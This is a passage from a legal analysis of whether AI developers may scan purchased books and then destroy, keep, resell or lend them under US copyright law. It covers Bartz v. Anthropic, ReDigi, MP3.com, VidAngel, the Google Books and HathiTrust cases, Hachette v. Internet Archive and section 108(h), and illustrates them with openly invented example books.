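He concluded that the law should treat the PDF as though Anthropic had put the paperback itself in its library.

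Alsup cited three older cases to support the point about convenience. The oil company Texaco lost its case, but the trial judge remarked that copying an article onto microfilm to save space might have been transformative. In the Google Books case, the appeals court approved digital copies that gave people information about books. In the 1984 Betamax case, the Supreme Court allowed people to record television programmes at home to watch later.

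Alsup found that the first factor strongly favoured fair use and that the amount copied favoured it too, because a company can't replace a book by copying only part of it. The creative nature of the books counted slightly against Anthropic.

He called the market factor neutral, although he assumed that if Anthropic could not have bought used paper copies, it would have bought digital ones from the authors, who could have charged more for them. In his view, copyright gives authors no right to that extra money. He quoted the Supreme Court's statement in Kirtsaeng that copyright owners have no right to charge different buyers different prices for the same book. But the student in Kirtsaeng hadn't copied anything, so the case is weaker support for a buyer who makes a new copy.

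The authors also worried that a digital library could leak in a way that print books could not. Alsup found no sign that Anthropic intended to share its scans or was unable to protect them from outsiders, and he noted that authors could sue over any leak.

Alsup refused to rule for Anthropic on further copies of the scans made for purposes other than training. Hundreds of engineers could open the files and make such copies, and Anthropic had avoided giving evidence about this.

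### What the destruction added

Because Anthropic had destroyed the print copy, Alsup could say that the number of copies had not gone up, which made the scan look like a replacement. He could also say, when considering the amount copied, that there was no surplus. When he weighed the factors together, he found fair use because Anthropic had destroyed the print copy and had not redistributed the digital one.

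Destroying the paper copies did not help Anthropic on market harm. If a developer scans a used paperback instead of buying an e-book, the author loses the same sale whether the developer throws the paperback away or keeps it.

Alsup did not write that a developer must destroy its books. He tied his conclusion to "the facts here", and nobody had asked him about a company that keeps the print books after scanning them. Two passages suggest that he might have accepted that practice. He called Anthropic's scans "even more clearly transformative" than the copying in Texaco, Google and Betamax, where the number of copies increased by at least one. That comparison makes sense only if extra copies can be transformative too. He also wrote that converting a print book to save space and allow searching was transformative "for that reason alone", without mentioning destruction.

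The Texaco comparison is weak, since Texaco lost and the microfilm remark was about something the company had not done. Still, the best reading is that destroying the books strengthened Anthropic's case and that Alsup left open whether Anthropic could have won without doing so. Ropes & Gray fairly described destructive scanning as "a key consideration" in the ruling.

Peter Gasston gives a less accurate summary in a blog post excerpted beneath the TechnoLlama article on book destruction. He wrote that AI companies are "not allowed to keep a physical copy after scanning due to copyright law". Guadamuz, who wrote the article, calls this reading of Bartz "not entirely accurate" because the ruling's logic is one of substitution. He adds that the ruling still gives companies an incentive to destroy books, and he thinks that incentive should not exist.

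Alsup wrote that all of Anthropic's copying was without the authors' authorisation, and he excused the scans as fair use. Mark Hyland (2026), in *Destructive scanning and the 'fair use' doctrine*, also misreads the ruling when he tells Irish lawyers that Alsup did not consider the scan an unauthorised copy. If that were so, Anthropic would not have needed a fair use defence. The difference matters because fair use depends on the facts, so a company that sold its scans, for example, could lose the defence.

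### Whether deleting the original cancels the copy

The Copyright Alliance's *AI Developers' Trail of Book Destruction*, posted in August 2026, criticises the ruling on several grounds. It first argues, correctly, that first sale does not cover digitising a book. The point works better against people who defend book scanning on social media than against Alsup, who used first sale only to show that Anthropic could keep or dispose of the paper copies and relied on fair use for the scans.

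The more serious objection is to the way he counted copies. The reproduction right covers making a copy, so the copyright owner can object to a new one even if the total stays the same. The leading case is about second-hand music.

ReDigi ran an online marketplace where people could resell songs they had bought from iTunes. To avoid making extra copies, its engineers designed a transfer that worked like this:

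1. The software checked that the seller had bought the file lawfully.
2. It broke the file into blocks of about 4,000 bytes.
3. It copied each block into the computer's temporary memory, deleted that block from the seller's stored file, and sent the copy to ReDigi's server.
4. The server put the blocks back together, and the buyer got sole access to the song.

The complete file never existed in two places at once. ReDigi compared it to a train that leaves one station and arrives at another.

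Judge Pierre Leval (2018), in *Capitol Records, LLC v. ReDigi Inc*, held for the Second Circuit that this was still reproduction. Storing the song on ReDigi's server fixed it in a new physical object, and the law counts that as a new copy. The court was "not free to disregard the terms of the statute" just because ReDigi had destroyed the old copy to make up for the new one. (ReDigi also could not stop sellers from keeping duplicates on a memory stick.)

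Under the reasoning that defeated ReDigi, a book that is scanned and then shredded has still been copied. Anthropic was in a worse position than ReDigi on this point because its scanners made an image of each page while the page still existed.

But the two cases differ on fair use, which Leval considered next. ReDigi lost because it made copies to sell to the record companies' customers at a lower price, and Leval expressly limited the decision to copying that competes with the owner in this way. In a footnote he added that if ReDigi had copied a user's music only to store it for that user, the copying would likely have been fair use, as home taping was in the Betamax case. He also noted that ReDigi had not given the music "in more convenient and usable form" to somebody already entitled to it. A company that scans its own books for its own staff is roughly giving them a more convenient form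 of something they are already entitled to use.

Leval also made the microfilm remark, as the trial judge in Texaco, and wrote the Google Books opinion. Over 26 years he was consistently more sympathetic to copying for storage or search than to copying for sale. So the Copyright Alliance goes too far when it says ReDigi "makes clear" that replacing a copy and destroying the original is not fair use. ReDigi establishes that deletion doesn't undo the copying, but deletion may still help to excuse it, depending on what the copier does next.

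Alsup did not cite ReDigi. He could have cited it and reached the same result, but he would have had to explain why the net number of copies matters when the statute doesn't mention it.

### Copying for convenience

Alsup's claim that a change of format can be transformative by itself is harder to defend. Guadamuz points out that US law has no general exception for format-shifting, and that the common belief that people may digitise records they own "rests on surprisingly little authority". The *Brief of Amici Curiae Professor and Scholars of Copyright and Intellectual Property* (2024), filed against the Internet Archive's lending of scanned books, goes further and states in a heading that format-shifting is not a transformative fair use.

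In the MP3.com case, the company, like Anthropic, started with a large purchase. It bought tens of thousands of CDs, copied them onto its servers and let subscribers play them over the internet. To hear an album, a subscriber had to put their own copy of the disc in a computer for a few seconds or buy one from a partner shop. MP3.com called this a "space shift", on the grounds that it only let people hear music they already owned without carrying the discs.

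In *UMG Recordings, Inc. v. MP3.com, Inc.* (2000), Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal trial court in Manhattan held that "space shift" was another way of saying that MP3.com was retransmitting the recordings in a new medium, which might be innovative but was not transformative. MP3.com argued that its service could only increase CD sales. Rakoff answered that this did not entitle it to take over another market, licensing music for online services, which the record companies had already begun to enter.

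Like Anthropic, MP3.com bought its originals, copied them whole and did so for profit. However, thousands of customers could listen to MP3.com's files for the same purpose as the CDs, while Anthropic kept its PDFs in-house. That difference is probably enough to explain the opposite results, but the judges' reasoning still conflicts. Rakoff would not accept a new medium as a transformation, and he counted the lost digital market that Alsup ignored. A judge who followed Rakoff would want a developer to show some purpose beyond owning the same book in a more convenient form.

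Training might be such a purpose. Rakoff distinguished MP3.com from the video game companies that had copied software to develop a new product, and an AI developer would say it is like those companies.

Alsup had no duty to follow MP3.com, which is not a decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, although the Copyright Alliance lists it as one. *Disney Enterprises v. VidAngel* (2017) is a bigger problem for his ruling because it is a Ninth Circuit decision, and those bind him.

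VidAngel streamed films with filters that let viewers cut out scenes they found objectionable. To do this, it copied about 2,500 works onto its server, and it also argued that it was only space-shifting. The panel held that the defence was unlikely to succeed and kept a preliminary injunction in place. VidAngel's service was commercial and competed with the studios, since surveys showed that half its customers would have watched the films without filters.

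Lawyers disagree about how much else the panel decided:

- The U.S. Copyright Office's summary reports that the panel treated space-shifting as not a fair use and described the case law as unanimous.
- Snell & Wilmer's *Ninth Circuit Construes Family Movie Act and Affirms Injunction Against Streaming Service* (2017), a law firm's account, reports that the panel rejected VidAngel's argument without deciding whether non-commercial space-shifting could be fair.
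- Project DisCo, a technology policy blog, complained that the panel should simply have distinguished a streaming business from a person copying a film at home, and had instead cast doubt on space-shifting generally.

The narrow reading helps Anthropic little, since a company that scans millions of books to build a product is not a person copying films at home. Anthropic's better argument is that VidAngel's customers watched the copies. Alsup distinguished Napster, another Ninth Circuit case, on similar grounds, because its users had shared millions of copies with strangers. He did not mention VidAngel, so his ruling offers the next judge no guidance on it.

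### The scans that Google and the libraries made

In the cases most favourable to scanning, nobody destroyed the books. Google borrowed them from university libraries, made page images and searchable text, and returned them. HathiTrust used such scans to build a database that let people search the full text without reading it, and gave people with print disabilities access to whole books. The Second Circuit held that both uses were fair in *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014), and that Google's search engine, with its short extracts, was also fair use in *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015).

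After the scanning, the library had its paper copy back and at least one new digital copy existed. By Alsup's way of counting, the number of copies had increased, but the scans were still fair use.

The Copyright Alliance uses the same facts against the developers, arguing that Google and HathiTrust returned the books while AI companies shred them. That difference may reflect well on Google, but it undermines the idea that copyright law rewards destruction. ReDigi lost even though it deleted the originals, and the libraries won while keeping theirs. In all of these cases, whether outsiders received a copy that could replace the original mattered much more than destruction.

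A developer could not simply borrow the result. Alsup explained why Google's scans were different from Anthropic's pirated library, and some of his reasons would apply to purchased books as well:

- Google and the libraries put each copy directly to a use that was fair in itself. Anthropic collected books in case they proved useful.
- Google and the libraries protected their scans with technical measures and contracts. Anthropic's library had no internal controls on who could open or copy a book.
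- Even so, the Second Circuit said that Google's search tool, with its extracts, tested the boundaries of fair use.

Deleting the scan may therefore matter more than destroying the book. In *Kelly v. Arriba Soft*, a Ninth Circuit case that Alsup discussed, an image search engine copied pictures at full size, made thumbnails from them and then deleted the full-size copies. The originals stayed on their owners' websites. A developer that scanned a book, trained on it and erased the PDF would be following the same pattern, and could keep the printed book. But developers want to keep their scans to train later models.

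The video game cases suggest the same conclusion. As Alsup described them, the judges asked whether the companies needed to copy the code to make compatible products. He didn't mention anyone asking whether the companies had thrown the cartridges away.

### One company destroys the book and another shelves it

Suppose two companies each buy a used copy of *The Spare Room*. One cuts off the spine, feeds the pages through a scanner and throws them out. The other photographs the book in a cradle and puts it back on a shelf. Each keeps its PDF on a secure server and trains the same kind of chatbot on it.

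A buyer who scans a book to train AI has two possible fair use arguments. The format-change argument is that the scan merely replaces the paper copy. The training argument is that training is a transformative use and the scan is a necessary step in it, as Google's scans were a step towards a search engine.

The company that destroyed the book can use the format-change argument exactly as Alsup accepted it. The company that shelved the book can't argue that one copy replaced another or that scanning saved space. It can still argue that the scan made the book searchable. But if its staff read the PDF while someone else reads the paperback, it has two working copies after buying one. That looks like Texaco, where scientists made extra copies of articles for their own shelves when the company already had them in its library.

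If a company defends its scan as a step in training, destroying the paper copy makes almost no difference. The company has to scan the book whether it keeps the paper or not. Training then makes many more copies, and it would be strange for one extra copy in a warehouse to decide the result. Judge Alsup rejected Anthropic's attempt to justify its entire library by training, but a company that scans only the books it trains on would have a stronger case than Anthropic had. Judge Chhabria, who judged Meta's pirated downloads by their eventual purpose, would presumably be at least as lenient about a scan of a purchased book.

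The table shows how the arguments combine. The entries for the company that keeps the book after scanning it are predictions, since no court has ruled on such a case.

| What happens | The company that destroys the book | The company that shelves the book |
|---|---|---|
| It trains on the scan, and the training is fair use | Scan is fair use under Bartz | Scan is probably fair use as a step in training |
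| It trains on the scan, and the training is not fair use | Scan may survive as a format change, but the training copies infringe | Scan probably infringes, and so do the training copies |
| It never trains on the scan | Scan is fair use under Bartz | Uncertain, since only searchability supports it |

Destroying the print copy is therefore most useful for books that a company scans but doesn't train on, and Anthropic had many of these. It gives little protection to a company that loses on training. If a court held that training on *The Spare Room* was unlawful because AI-written thrillers were taking its sales, a company that had shredded its copy would still have a lawful PDF but couldn't train on it.

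The Copyright Alliance, however, argues that destroying books should count against fair use, because courts may consider the public interest and copyright exists to spread knowledge. This argument is weak for a recent thriller like *The Spare Room*, because nobody loses access to the novel when a developer destroys one used paperback. It would be stronger for a 1948 monograph with a handful of surviving copies, particularly if the developer kept the only scan to itself. None of the scanning decisions rests on this argument, but a judge could accept it.

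### How much weight the ruling carries

Like the rest of the decision, Alsup's ruling on scanning binds no other judge, and because the case settled, no appeals court reviewed it.

The appeals that followed are unlikely to change that. Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ* reports that two law firms are appealing because the court left them out of the lawyers' fee award. An appeal about fees, or about whether a settlement is fair to the class, doesn't give the Ninth Circuit a reason to rule on format change.

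The ruling is stronger than it looks because Anthropic asked for judgment without a trial, which meant Alsup had to read the evidence in the authors' favour, and Anthropic still won on the scans. But the authors seem to have argued the point only briefly. When Alsup describes their complaint about the change of format, he cites two pages and a footnote of their brief. A later plaintiff who built a case around scanning and led with VidAngel and ReDigi would give a judge much more to answer.

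The OpenAI litigation in New York probably won't supply that case. The Copyright Alliance (2026) filed a brief there in October attacking OpenAI's reliance on Bartz. The brief doesn't cite ReDigi, MP3.com or VidAngel, the cases the group had used against the scanning ruling in August, presumably because the group did not think scanning was at issue. If the question did come up, Judge Stein would have to follow the Second Circuit, which has approved scanning for search but rejected both copying for resale and the Internet Archive's defence of lending out its scans.

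A company choosing a policy in December 2026 can therefore buy, scan and destroy books as Anthropic did, which one trial ruling in an AI case directly supports. Alternatively, it can keep the books and rely on the appeals court decisions in Google and HathiTrust and on the argument that training is fair use. If training is fair use, destroying a book that the company trains on adds little legal advantage.

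### Unrenewed books

None of this applies to a book in the public domain. Nobody renewed the copyright in *The Long Orchard*, the invented 1948 novel, so it expired in 1976 at the end of its first term, and scanning the book can't infringe it. A developer that buys a copy can scan it, keep the paper copy, make a second scan for another office and post the text online, all without relying on fair use. It also has no copyright reason to shred the book.

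If the developer shreds its copy, it must have a reason other than the copyright in that novel, such as the cost of scanning the book intact or a company rule that treats every book alike.

A developer that isn't sure of a book's copyright status might have a small reason to destroy the print copy after scanning it. If its search missed a renewal filed under another title, it would have scanned a protected book, and if it had not trained on the text, the format-change argument might be its best defence. This applies only if the developer intended to keep the scans private, since Alsup's reasoning depended on Anthropic not sharing its copies.

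## Lending liability and the choice to destroy, keep or resell the book

People who argue online about book scanning often give another legal reason for the shredding. They say AI companies destroy their books to avoid losing a lawsuit like the one publishers won against the Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library that kept printed books and lent out scans of them.

The Internet Archive kept its print books, but it lost because it gave readers whole scans of them. It would almost certainly have lost even if it had destroyed the print copies.

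### How the Archive lent its scans

The Archive began lending scans in 2011. Most of the books came through Better World Books, a second-hand dealer that later sold to Anthropic as well. Judge John Koeltl (2023), in *Hachette Book Group, Inc. v. Internet Archive*, described how the service worked:

1. A related non-profit bought the books or accepted them as donations and sent them to the Archive's scanning centres.
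2. Operators turned the pages and photographed each one, leaving the binding whole.
3. The paper books went into shipping containers and stayed there.
4. The Archive posted the scans online. Anyone with an email address could borrow up to ten books at a time, for up to 14 days each, and software stopped borrowers from copying a downloaded book or opening it after the loan ended.

In controlled digital lending, a library lends a scan to one reader at a time for each print copy it owns and keeps out of circulation. A library with three copies of a novel could lend three scans, or two print copies and one scan, but no more than three in total.

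From 2018 the Archive also counted copies that other libraries owned. If it and three partner libraries each had one copy of *Little House on the Prairie*, four people could borrow the scan at once. The Archive had no way to check that its partners had taken their copies off the shelves. It knew that some had not, which meant one purchased copy could serve two readers at once, but it never took action against them.

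When the pandemic closed libraries in March 2020, the Archive suspended the one-copy-per-loan rule and let up to 10,000 people borrow the same scan. On 1 June, Hachette, HarperCollins, Wiley and Penguin Random House sued over 127 books, including Zora Neale Hurston's *Their Eyes Were Watching God* (1937) and *The Catcher in the Rye*. The Archive restored the limit two weeks later.

Koeltl rejected the Archive's ordinary lending, with the limit in place, before he addressed the suspension in one paragraph. Many online accounts nevertheless blame the suspension for the Archive's defeat.

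### Why free loans competed with e-books

In *Hachette Book Group, Inc. v. Internet Archive*, Judge Koeltl ruled for the publishers on all four fair use factors in March 2023. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit affirmed on 4 September 2024, and its opinion is now the leading decision on lending scanned books.

The Archive argued that its service was transformative because it made library lending more efficient, relying on the Betamax case about home taping. The judges answered that broadcasters had invited viewers to watch for free, whereas the publishers had never invited anyone to read their books for free online. E-books already offered the same convenience, and people borrowed the Archive's scans for the same reason they buy books, to read them.

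The appeals judges treated the Archive's lending as non-commercial, disagreeing with Koeltl. He had called it commercial because the Archive asked for donations and took a cut when readers clicked through to buy a used copy, but the judges thought this income was too remote from the lending. The Archive still lost, so an AI company that lent out its scans could hardly expect to do better.

Market harm was easier to see in the Internet Archive case than in the AI training cases. Publishers license e-books to libraries for one reader at a time, often on terms that expire. HarperCollins sold licences that ended after 26 loans, and library licences brought Penguin about $59 million a year. The Archive's scans gave libraries much the same product for free, and one of its presentations to them was subtitled "Or, You Don't Have to Buy it Again!"

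The Archive hired economists to show that it had done no harm. One reasoned that if its loans were replacing paid ones, library e-book loans should have risen when it restored its lending limit in June 2020. They fell instead, and Hachette's e-book sales fell by 29%. The judges were not persuaded, because the study could not separate the effect of restoring the limit from the fading of a pandemic surge in e-book reading.

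The publishers offered no sales data. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that they did not need any, because the Archive had to prove fair use and it was obvious that free copies of the same text would replace paid ones. Meta also had to prove fair use, but the authors who sued it lost for lack of evidence. Their theory of market harm depended on several more inferences, since nobody was reading their books through Llama.

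### What happened to the collection

The publishers asked for an injunction covering all their books in print, but in August 2023 Koeltl limited it to those they also sold or licensed as e-books. All 127 books in the suit had e-book editions, so neither side had argued about books without one. Koeltl left open whether the result would be the same for those books. The publishers thought it should be, because a copyright owner may choose not to enter a market. The Archive pointed to a case about university course readings in which the lack of a digital licence had helped the copier.

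Separately, the Archive agreed with the publishers' trade association to stop lending any member's book on request, and in return the association promised not to support further suits over controlled digital lending. By the time of Internet Archive's *Lending of Digitized Books*, a post written after the appeal, the Archive had removed more than 500,000 books and expected to remove many more. The Internet Archive (2024) then announced that it would not appeal to the Supreme Court. This decision triggered a payment of undisclosed size, which the publishers' association said would "substantially" cover their legal costs, according to Publishers Weekly's *Internet Archive Copyright Case Ends Without Supreme Court Review* (2024).

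The Internet Archive (2023) told its users that it could still scan books for preservation, lend out-of-print ones and show short extracts. Readers with print disabilities can still open the removed books, according to the Internet Archive's *Why are so many books listed as borrow unavailable*. Other libraries have less guidance. Ropes & Gray's *Controlled Digital Lending After Hachette Book Group, Inc. v. Internet Archive* (2024) called the future of controlled digital lending uncertain.

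### Whether keeping the paper mattered

The publishers didn't object to the shipping containers or to some of the Archive's uses of the scans, including search indexing and research by text and data mining, in which software looks for patterns in large collections. Koeltl wrote that the Archive could keep using the scans in the ways the Google Books and HathiTrust decisions allowed. Text mining was the use in the case most similar to AI training, but the publishers' decision not to challenge it is not a ruling that it was lawful.

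On appeal, the Archive asked the court to let it lend at least the scans of books it owned itself, whose paper copies it kept locked away. The judges refused, because their analysis "would not be substantially different" for those books. They also quoted the ReDigi decision, in which deleting the seller's music file had not excused making a new one. On that reasoning, shredding the paper copies would not have helped the Archive either.

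The popular explanation is possible, since Koeltl decided the lending case about a year before Anthropic started its scanning project and the company's lawyers could have had it in mind. But the one document known to explain the cutting gives cost as the reason. Hyland suggests that the Bartz ruling may have set off the boom in second-hand sales. That ruling fits orders placed after June 2025 better than the lending case does, but it can't explain Anthropic's own purchases, which came first.

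The lending case was decided on the fact that the Archive's borrowers got complete books. A developer's customers normally don't, so the comparison with AI developers fails on that point, although the Copyright Alliance calls the case perhaps the closest on its facts to what they do. The opinion does hurt developers in one respect, because the appeals judges wrote that putting a book into a new medium makes a derivative work and is not transformative. A trial judge in New York would therefore find it very hard to agree with Alsup about format changes.

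The Archive's defeat therefore weakens the argument that depends on destroying the book more than the argument that scanning is a step in training. A developer in New York that shredded its books because of that defeat would be relying on the weaker of its two defences.

### Five choices for a protected book

If a company buys and scans a copy of *The Spare Room*, the scan needs permission or must qualify as fair use, whether the company then destroys, keeps or resells the book.

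| Choice | Exclusive rights engaged | Closest ruling | How certain the answer is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan it and destroy the paper | Reproduction | Bartz | Fair use, according to one trial judge; doubtful in New York if the company never trains on the scan |
| Scan it and store the paper | Reproduction | Google Books and HathiTrust | Probably fair use if the scan is for training and training is fair use |
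| Scan it and sell or donate the paper | Reproduction; also distribution, but first sale covers the paperback | None is close | Unsettled, and the riskiest way of saving the paper |
| Scan it and lend the paper | Reproduction; also distribution, but first sale covers the paperback | Google Books and HathiTrust | Probably fair use if the scan is only for training and training is fair use |
| Scan it and lend the scan | Reproduction, distribution, derivative works and public display | Hachette | Almost certainly infringement, because the novel is on sale as an e-book |

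Resale is the hardest of the three options to predict. Say the company pays $8 for a used copy, photographs it in a cradle and sells it on for $6. It now has a permanent scan for $2, and the next company can do the same with the same paperback. Ten developers could each end up with a scan, though the author was paid for only one sale. The developers would answer that authors earn nothing from second-hand sales, so Andrea Bartz earns the same whether ten companies pass round one used copy or buy ten. That is a good answer if they would all have bought used copies, but she has lost sales if some would have bought new ones.

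Reselling also makes it harder to rely on Bartz v. Anthropic, where Judge Alsup's reasoning began from the fact that Anthropic had bought its books and was entitled to keep them. A company that sells a book after scanning it still has the text but no longer owns a purchased copy. It would have to defend the scan entirely on the basis of training, and deleting the scan afterwards would help its case. Giving the book to a library has the same legal effect as selling it, although a judge who considers the public interest may view it more favorably.

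Lending the paperback after scanning it is safer than it sounds. Koeltl accepted that the Archive had the right to lend print books it had lawfully acquired. Google returned the books it scanned to university libraries, which could lend them again while Google kept its copies. The risk is that staff read the scan while someone else reads the paperback, which can also happen when a company keeps the book on its shelves.

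Few AI developers want to lend out scans, but some might do something similar, such as posting a dataset of complete books or letting a chatbot show whole chapters on request. Limiting each scan to one reader at a time wouldn't protect them from liability, just as it didn't protect the Internet Archive.

A critic quoted in The Jerusalem Post says a lab that keeps a scanned book, donates it or deposits the scan in a public archive has "weaker legal footing" than one that shreds everything. He is right that a ruling directly supports shredding but not keeping or donating. However, no court has held anyone liable for preserving the paper copy. Depositing the scan in a public archive is different because it gives readers a new copy, and a lab that did so would be just as liable if it had shredded the book.

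### One purchase serving two users

If a company keeps the paper copy after scanning a book, an author who sues can argue that the company paid for one copy and now has two to use. Destroying the paper copy removes this argument entirely. The company also can't lend, sell or misplace the book afterward, and it doesn't have to prove what its staff did with the copy. The author can still argue that the scan itself was an unlicensed copy.

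A promise not to lend the paper copies would deal with most of the same risk. After scanning the books, the company could seal them in a warehouse, log every box and let nobody read them, as the Archive did with its own copies. Only the scans would be in use as long as the company kept its promise.

The remaining risk is that the promise isn't kept. The Archive's partner libraries were supposed to take their copies off the shelves, but some didn't, and Koeltl used that against the Archive. A company's creditors might also sell the warehoused books in a bankruptcy, or a new manager might open a staff library. Even then, first sale would cover the loan or sale of the paper copies, and the author's complaint would still be about the scan.

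Compared with storing the books in a well-kept warehouse, destroying them mostly makes proof easier. A cautious lawyer may value that, and destruction also avoids the cost of storage. A million books, each two centimetres thick, would fill 20 kilometres of shelf, and a company that had already cut off the spines to save money on scanning would be storing loose paper.

### The same choices for an unrenewed book

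All five choices are lawful for an unrenewed book such as *The Long Orchard*, the hypothetical 1948 novel. A developer could lend the scan to 10,000 people at once. Koeltl noted that the Archive remained free to scan and distribute the public-domain books in its collection, and its website offers millions of them without restriction.

The only uncertainty is whether the book is in the public domain, and a mistake about that matters more if the developer shares the scan than if it only trains on it. A developer that had missed a renewal could still defend a private scan as a step in training, whether it had destroyed, kept or resold the paper copy. It would have almost no defence for lending or posting the scan of a renewed novel that was on sale as an e-book. If the novel had no e-book edition, the developer would at least be arguing the question that Koeltl left open. A careful developer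 would therefore check the records most thoroughly for books it meant to share, and could spend less on checking those it meant only to train on.

The edition scanned also matters. In a comment on the Internet Archive's 2024 announcement, someone posting as IMSLP, a free library of sheet music, listed *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* and Kate Chopin's *The Awakening* among the titles the Archive had withdrawn. A modern edition of either may contain a protected introduction or notes. If a publisher had reissued *The Long Orchard* in 1985 with a new preface, a developer that wanted to post the book would do better to scan a 1948 copy or leave out the preface.

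### Libraries and the last 20 years of copyright

Section 108(h) lets libraries copy unavailable books in their last 20 years of copyright. Congress created this exception in the 1998 Act that added those 20 years. Renewed books from 1951 will become eligible on 1 January 2027.

The invented 1948 monograph *Barge Traffic on the Upper Ohio* entered the last 20 years of its copyright term at the start of 2024. Before digitising it, a university library would have to make a reasonable investigation to confirm that no publisher was selling the book, that nobody could get a copy at a reasonable price, and that the copyright owner had not filed a notice to the contrary with the Copyright Office.

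If the book passes, the library may copy it digitally, distribute it and display it for preservation, scholarship or research. This goes well beyond what fair use allowed the Internet Archive. The exemption would not have protected the Archive's loans of Hurston's *Their Eyes Were Watching God*, because the publishers were selling the novel. It was in its last 20 years of copyright when they sued. The Archive didn't rely on section 108, and Koeltl did not decide whether an online library counts as a library under it.

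The price condition is hard to apply to the monograph because the statute doesn't specify whether second-hand copies count. If they do, a single $20 copy on AbeBooks could rule out the exception.

A commercial developer normally doesn't qualify for this exception, whether or not it could meet these conditions. It covers only libraries and archives, including non-profit educational institutions that function as one. Section 108(a) also requires that they copy without any direct or indirect commercial advantage, and that their collections be open to the public or at least to outside researchers. Anthropic's private library of PDFs meets none of these requirements.

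A company cannot get round these limits by using the library's scan. Under section 108(h)(3), the exception does not cover later uses by anyone other than the library, so a developer that trained on the library's copy of the monograph would need its own fair use defence. But it would have the text without buying and cutting up one of the few surviving copies.
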